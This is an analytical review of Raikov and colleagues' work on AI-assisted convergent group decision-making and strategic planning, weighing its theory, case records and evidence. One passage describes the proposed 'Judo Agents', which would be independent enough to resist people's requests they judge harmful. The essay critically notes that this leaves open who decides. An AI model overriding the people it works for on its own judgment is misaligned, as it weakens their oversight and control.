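In the same slides, Raikov uses the sampling theorem to argue that digital messages lose part of what people mean. By this theorem, a signal whose highest frequency is *F* can be reconstructed exactly from samples taken every 1/(2*F*) seconds. For sound up to 4,000 hertz, 8,000 samples a second are enough. Raikov holds that thoughts and states of consciousness have no highest frequency, and that discrete signals therefore cannot fully convey them. But nobody has measured the spectrum of a thought, and it is not clear that a thought is a signal of this kind. The argument would also apply equally to people talking in the same room, because speech and hearing have limited frequency ranges too.

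### Hybrid reality

Raikov and Pirani together extend the theory from groups of people to groups that include AI. They call the setting hybrid reality, an unstable system in which people and AI coexist and affect each other. Raikov starts from human discussion and works down, while Pirani starts from simple software agents and works up through "holons", units that are both wholes and parts of something larger, like a department in a ministry.

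Raikov and Pirani propose an "equation of hybrid reality", which in its simplest form is

⟨*S*, *E*, *X*⟩ = *T*(⟨*S*, *E*, *X*⟩)

*X* is what someone observes, *E* is the observer, *S* is the surrounding society, and *T* is a transformation of all three. A solution is a fixed point, a state that the transformation leaves unchanged. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" has the fixed point 2. Applying it repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

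Suppose the office lets an AI system rate its staff. The ratings change how people work, their work changes the data, and the data change the ratings. If another round changes nothing, the office has reached a fixed point. But the staff may just have learned to get high ratings while the public still waits in line. The equation holds whether the stable state is good or bad. Raikov and Pirani specify no *T* for any actual group, so the equation describes the problem but does not yet solve it.

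They also write that the new semantics, possibly with quantum and relativistic effects, would have "informational power" 30–50 orders of magnitude above that of traditional approaches, a factor of between 10³⁰ and 10⁵⁰. The paper gives no unit, and the size of the claim depends on it. A hundred coins can lie in about 10³⁰ arrangements of heads and tails, and 166 coins in about 10⁵⁰, yet the coins store only 100 and 166 bits. If the measure is the number of atoms, a whole brain has only 10²⁶, which is less than even the lower factor.

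Pirani has since taken hybrid reality in a more cautious direction, in work without Raikov. In *Judo Agents*, Pirani, Tomazzoli and Spalazzi (2026) put keeping the mixed system stable and people in charge ahead of reaching a goal. Their proposed agents would show how uncertain they are, hand decisions to people when uncertainty passes a set threshold, and step in when optimisation in one part threatens the whole system. Together, the agents would form a boundary that filters what passes between people, machines and their environment.

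This gives hybrid reality a clearer purpose than the equation did, but it leaves a conflict over authority. The agents should preserve human sovereignty, yet they should also be independent enough to resist harmful requests from people, in a "symbiosis between moral peers", and somebody has to decide which requests are harmful. The paper is conceptual and offers no empirical evidence, and it describes measuring the "systemic integrity" the agents should protect as an open research problem.

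### The test of AI mathematics

In *Contradiction*, Raikov and Pirani wrote that current AI could recognise, predict and answer easy questions, but could not think, understand, or pose and solve problems. They said those abilities would require a new kind of AI that included the human observer and perhaps drew on quantum effects. They hoped that people and AI together would then solve long-standing problems in science.

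Part of this is now out of date. In December 2026, djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse* on the forum LessWrong, tracking recent progress on the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most. By djbinder's count, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. djbinder therefore found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine might sometimes find by trying many cases.

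So AI can solve hard problems without the new semantics. This weakens an important part of the theory, because a mathematical discovery after years of failure is a classic case of the insight that Raikov says formal methods cannot reach. Either such discoveries do not need that kind of insight, or AI can achieve something equivalent. The results are weaker evidence about whether AI can pose problems, since mathematicians had already asked these questions.

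Success in mathematics is also weak evidence that an AI system has the tacit knowledge people bring to a strategic meeting. A mathematical problem is stated exactly and others can check a proposed proof, but neither is true of a plan for a region. A system that can prove a theorem may still lack the knowledge that two deputies distrust each other, or that the staff will quietly ignore a new rule.

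But some information missing from a model could still be formalised. A deputy could write down the distrust in one sentence but may keep silent out of caution. Other knowledge is harder to put into words, such as an experienced manager's sense that a meeting is about to go wrong. Raikov's theory treats both as non-formalizable semantics, although a confidential questionnaire may be enough to learn what the deputy thinks.

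## Where were the procedures used, and did AI improve strategic foresight?

The case for the convergence rules depends on what happened when groups used them. Raikov reports many uses, mostly for Russian public authorities. These include strategies for redeveloping parts of Moscow, for the Russian information technology market and for a Russian–Israeli partnership in science and innovation. He also lists uses in education, public health, social security, housing and utilities, property management, population and youth policy, and the calculation of television ratings. He says the results also helped develop several government situation centres and create business strategies for some companies.

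Raikov gives no measurement showing that AI improved a group's foresight in any of these cases. For most of them, he does not say who took part, what the group recommended or whether the client followed the advice.

### Records of use

Raikov's account is the only source for the Moscow redevelopment, the information technology strategy, the Israeli partnership and most of the social policy work. Slides by Ermakov and colleagues include a map of factors such as a lake, a forest, roads, the local population and an investor, which looks like a model for developing a site. But the slides don't name a site, and Raikov co-wrote them.

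His connection with the situation centres is better documented, since he coordinated the president's centre until 1999. One reviewer of the 2010 book by Gubanov and colleagues was S. F. Tankov, an official in the special communications branch of the Federal Guard Service, which supervises the centres. At least one official there therefore knew the method. This does not show that the centres adopted it, and Shedij's complaint in 2021 that their staff were unprepared for modern expert methods suggests that it had not spread far.

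The Moscow tourism project, in which participants condensed about 70 factors into 15, also appears in a seminar notice from the Institute of Control Sciences. The notice announces a talk on justifying the city's draft tourism strategy to 2025 with collective cognitive modelling. The topics include focus groups, a five-level tree of goals and the use of big data to check the model. The notice is not an independent assessment, because Raikov worked at the institute and Novikov, his co-author on the 2010 book, led the seminar. It is also unclear from the talk's title whether the modelling shaped the draft or was done afterwards to support it. If it was done afterwards, the city would have learned little from it about whether a different strategy would have been better.

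The people who built the software were also close to Raikov. He thanks four colleagues for creating the e-expertise system, and three of them, Ermakov, Merkulov and Panfilov, worked at New Strategies, the analytical agency he directed. Two Russian public funds gave grants for the system between 2012 and 2014, so they evidently thought the idea worth developing, but the reports of success come from the team that developed it.

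### The space project

Raikov gives more detail about a large space project, which he does not name. He wanted to forecast its successes and risks.

For forecasts of this kind, his team assumes that more than 100 factors affect success and groups them around three basic ones: management, reputation and the complexity of the problem. Experts then answer questions on topics such as market size, the investment needed in research and development, and how fast the team's intellectual capacity is growing. Each question comes with a scale and a request for a comment.

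In the space project, 17 experts built the cognitive model. A genetic algorithm then searched for the combination of efforts that would bring the desired result, and reached a solution after more than 700 populations of candidate plans. The output was a set of points on scales from −1 to 1, which Raikov read as advice to redistribute effort among four factors: the principal, management, research and development, and consumers.

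The number of populations shows how long the software searched. If each population held 50 plans (an invented figure), the software tested 35,000 plans, far more than 17 people could discuss. But every test used the same arrows, so a longer search could not correct a mistake in the experts' judgements, and could even make its effect worse. Suppose two measures would each improve the project by 0.3, but the experts rate one at 0.4 and the other at 0.2. The software will choose the overrated measure and predict a gain of 0.4, but the actual gain will be 0.3. An optimiser tends to pick options the experts have overrated, so the gains it predicts tend to be too high.

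Raikov says his approach speeds up group decisions significantly, but for this case he reports no measured time savings and no comparison with a group using another method. He also does not report whether the managers shifted their efforts as advised or how the project turned out. The case shows that a group can follow the procedure from questionnaire to recommendation, but not whether the recommendation was good.

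### What the language model does

Raikov, Giretti, Pirani, Spalazzi and Guo brought language models into the method in 2024, in *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation*. The paper mainly covers how an AI system can explain its conclusions to the people who use them. They write that the approach has so far been "implemented in fragments" in strategic models of regional development.

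They list the parts of their planning experiments as big data analysis, deep learning, market forecasts, goal setting, cognitive modelling, expert discussion, language-model inference and the writing of the plan. They do not assign the language model to a particular step. It might suggest goals, draft the map, explain a forecast or write up the plan, and each use would need a different test. They describe the human role more clearly: experts discuss the situation, supply knowledge of their field and control the software as it solves the direct and inverse problems.

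The theory gives the language model a larger role. In the theorem behind the convergence rules, *A* was the model that works out the result of each plan. The five authors now assign this task to an "ontological LLM operator", which turns one state of goals and resources into another. The theorem requires a single result for each plan, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. Somebody would have to hold the language model's settings constant or combine its answers, and the authors do not explain how.

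The planning sessions they cite are mostly Raikov's earlier projects:

| Project | What the authors report |
|---|---|
| Tourism in a large city | Quick collective modelling, supported by big data |
| Digital technology needs of economic sectors | Software drafted the cognitive model |
| A manufacturer's strategic risk | Cognitive modelling combined with blockchain |
| Youth policy in one region | Structured information turned a divergent discussion into a convergent one |
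| Development of a region | Experts compared scenarios, and deep learning helped to check and create the models |

The authors say that, in their experience, a cognitive model may have 12 to 20 factors. They don't report how many people took part in these sessions or how long the sessions lasted, and they don't compare any plan with what happened later.

They report that software that created cognitive models automatically was only 33% accurate, which they attribute partly to the small amount of training data. They do not say what the 33% measures. If it means that a third of the arrows are right, a draft with 60 arrows has 40 wrong ones, and in the office example a single wrong arrow was enough to reverse the advice. In Raikov's earlier tests, accuracy in identifying a model's factors reached 93%. The two figures are compatible because recognising factors is easier than building a whole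 model with them.

The authors believe that language models can raise this accuracy "crucially". In support, they describe asking several language models whether photonic AI, which would compute with light, is feasible. The answers covered how to make complex photonic materials. This may be useful to a materials scientist, but it does not test whether a language model can draw the right arrows between wages, migration and school places. Language models have improved greatly since 2024 and may now draft much better maps. Testing this would require comparing their arrows with evidence about real causes, or at least with maps that experts drew without seeing the models' drafts.

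### The imaginary chatbot

The longest example in the 2024 paper is a thought experiment about a chatbot called AIxyzChat, whose goal is to keep its buyers satisfied. The chatbot draws a causal loop diagram, a map of causes and effects that feed back into one another. It then converts the diagram into a simulation with stocks, such as the number of buyers, and flows, such as new buyers per day. It can influence the result by helping to write new features for itself and by advertising them.

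The authors simulate 100 days in which the chatbot takes no action, partial action or full action. Full action brings in the most buyers, but this result follows from the authors' assumptions. They supplied the equations, which the chatbot would only "hypothetically" have found by analysing data. They acknowledge that AI in 2024 could not fully automate this kind of modelling.

The example does contain a useful idea for meetings, which is to treat an unexplained effect as a reason to ask for help. In one of the diagrams, for instance, an upgrade was meant to please users but made them less willing to accept the product. The authors put such an effect on the map as an unknown factor and estimate its strength. People then query the AI system about effects that puzzle them, and the system refers effects it cannot classify to people.

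In the public office, for instance, if quality fell after training by more than the cost explains, a moderator could add a factor called "unknown", ask the staff about it and learn that the older employees fear dismissal. This is better than leaving the missing knowledge off the map, but it works only if somebody notices the effect and the staff are willing to talk.

In *J-методика*, Dzheiranyan and Plaksin (2024) give more practical instructions for organising group expertise with generative AI. They apply these instructions to risk management and compare several popular chatbots. HSE University lists the chapter among its publications and also has a profile of Raikov, but he did not co-write the chapter, and its results are not evidence for his method.

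### From a team to a democracy, and to groups of states

Raikov has also proposed the method for much larger groups. In *Accelerating technology for self-organising networked democracy* (2018), he wants to help authorities, companies, experts and citizens form strategies together over networks. He argues that traditional group decision support works poorly there, especially when most factors are vague and unquantified. He includes one example from practice.

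Raikov describes a team as people whose interests almost coincide, and a principal can settle any remaining disputes. But citizens often want incompatible things. If one neighbourhood wants a bypass and another would have to live beside it, a clearer tree of goals may only show them why they disagree. A moderator who pushes them towards agreement may hide the losers' objections, so a democratic version of the procedures needs a fair rule for making decisions when people can't agree.

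By March 2026 Raikov's ambitions had grown again. In slides on AI-accelerated planning, he proposes to support the Digital Belt and Road programme, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The subjects include climate, energy, migration, regional conflicts and disasters. He expects the planning to involve several states with different goals, unreliable information and thousands of factors.

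People could not score a map of this size by hand. A thousand factors have 999,000 possible arrows between them, and at five seconds each, one person would need about 58 days without a break. Software would have to draft nearly everything, so the 33% accuracy is a serious obstacle. The slides contain no results from planning sessions.

Most of Raikov's 2025 and 2026 publications listed in the slides are about photonic computing. He hopes it will raise supercomputer performance by five or six orders of magnitude and so speed up decisions. The project has a technology readiness level of 2 to 3, meaning it has a concept, a design and algorithms but no working prototype. In *Architecture of full-analogue photonic AI for non-standard problem solving*, Raikov (2026) applies the convergent method to a thought experiment about cosmic strings and the structure of photons. He says the method kept the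 research stable and purposeful. The paper presents a single author's reasoning about physics, so it offers no evidence about how groups decide.

Faster hardware would help little in an ordinary strategic meeting. If simulations take six minutes of a six-hour meeting, a computer a million times faster would shorten it by less than 2%, because the participants would still need the rest of the time to understand each other. The benefit would be greater for a model with thousands of factors, if the model was right.

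### Speed, coverage, decisions and forecasts

Raikov tends to present the benefits together, but a group can gain one without the others.

Raikov's evidence for **faster agreement** is his own experience. He says that a group that follows the rules will find a solution after one or two rounds, and that practical use has demonstrated the acceleration. Without timings, we can't tell how much time the rules save. Extra preparation could also mean the principal gets the decision later, for example if a meeting shrinks from two days to one but the moderators spend three more days on questionnaires and models. If a session does end sooner, the reason may be the limit of five to seven words per answer, which any chairman could impose without the rest of the theory.

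**Wider coverage of factors** has the best support, from the 93% accuracy in the document tests. But if those tests scored the software against factors that experts had already chosen, a high score shows that it can recover the experts' list and is little evidence that it can find factors they missed. The procedure also loses much of any added breadth when it reduces the map to between 12 and 20 factors. An organiser could measure the gain directly by counting the important factors the software adds that a separate panel missed.

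The evidence for better decisions is weaker. A client may adopt a strategy because it is good, because it confirms what the client already wanted, or because the staff who helped write it support it. To show that the plan was better, Raikov would need results from comparable organisations that planned differently.

**More accurate forecasts** are the hardest benefit to establish. In the 2010 book, Gubanov and colleagues called networked forecasting promising but said it was not yet widely used. They cited research suggesting that collective intelligence can work for forecasting, and added that the most reliable forecast comes from the people who make and carry out the decisions.

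That last remark mixes foresight with control. The same book distinguishes exploratory forecasts, about what may happen, from normative ones, about how and when to reach a desired state. Strategic meetings mostly produce normative forecasts, which people then act on. The authors note that a forecast can fulfil itself, as when a predicted price rise leads sellers to raise prices. It can also defeat itself, as they think the nuclear winter model of the 1980s did by helping bring about cuts in Soviet and American weapons.

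A project's success or failure is a poor test of the forecast behind it. If experts warn that a shortage of engineers will delay a spacecraft, the manager may hire more and launch on time, which would make a sound forecast look wrong. A fairer test would include questions the group cannot influence, such as next year's inflation, and would record the answers in advance as probabilities.

The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose that three experts give an event probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.6. After a convergent discussion, all three say 0.8. If events of this kind in fact happen 60% of the time, the expected scores are

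before: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

after: 0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.28

The group now fully agrees, but its forecast is worse. If the true frequency were 80%, the same discussion would have improved the forecast. Agreement therefore cannot be used as a measure of accuracy, and a test needs many questions because the score on any single one depends on luck.

Researchers have not settled how people and AI should share this work. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue on AI and strategy, lists as open questions how to measure success and which combinations of human oversight and AI work best. Experiments on other procedures could help answer them, but, for example, a good result for a chatbot that advises individual forecasters would not show that Raikov's rules work in a moderated group.

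Language models make it easy to produce polished strategy papers, but they may also weaken people's sense that the work is their own, make them think about it and remember it less, and give them more information than they can use, especially when time is short. Given the 2010 book's warning about models that people did not build themselves, a draft from a language model could save the group a day of scoring, but the members could then all distrust the resulting map or all accept it without checking.

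A controlled test would have to separate the effect of the AI from that of the rest of the procedure. Organisers could randomly assign similar groups to ordinary moderation or the convergent rules, each with or without a language model. All the groups would get the same documents and time limit, and would answer the same forecasting questions before and after the discussion. If the groups using the convergent rules agreed sooner with or without a language model, the rules would explain the faster agreement. If only the groups with a language model forecast better, the improvement would be due to the AI, and an ordinary chairman using a language model could get the same benefit.
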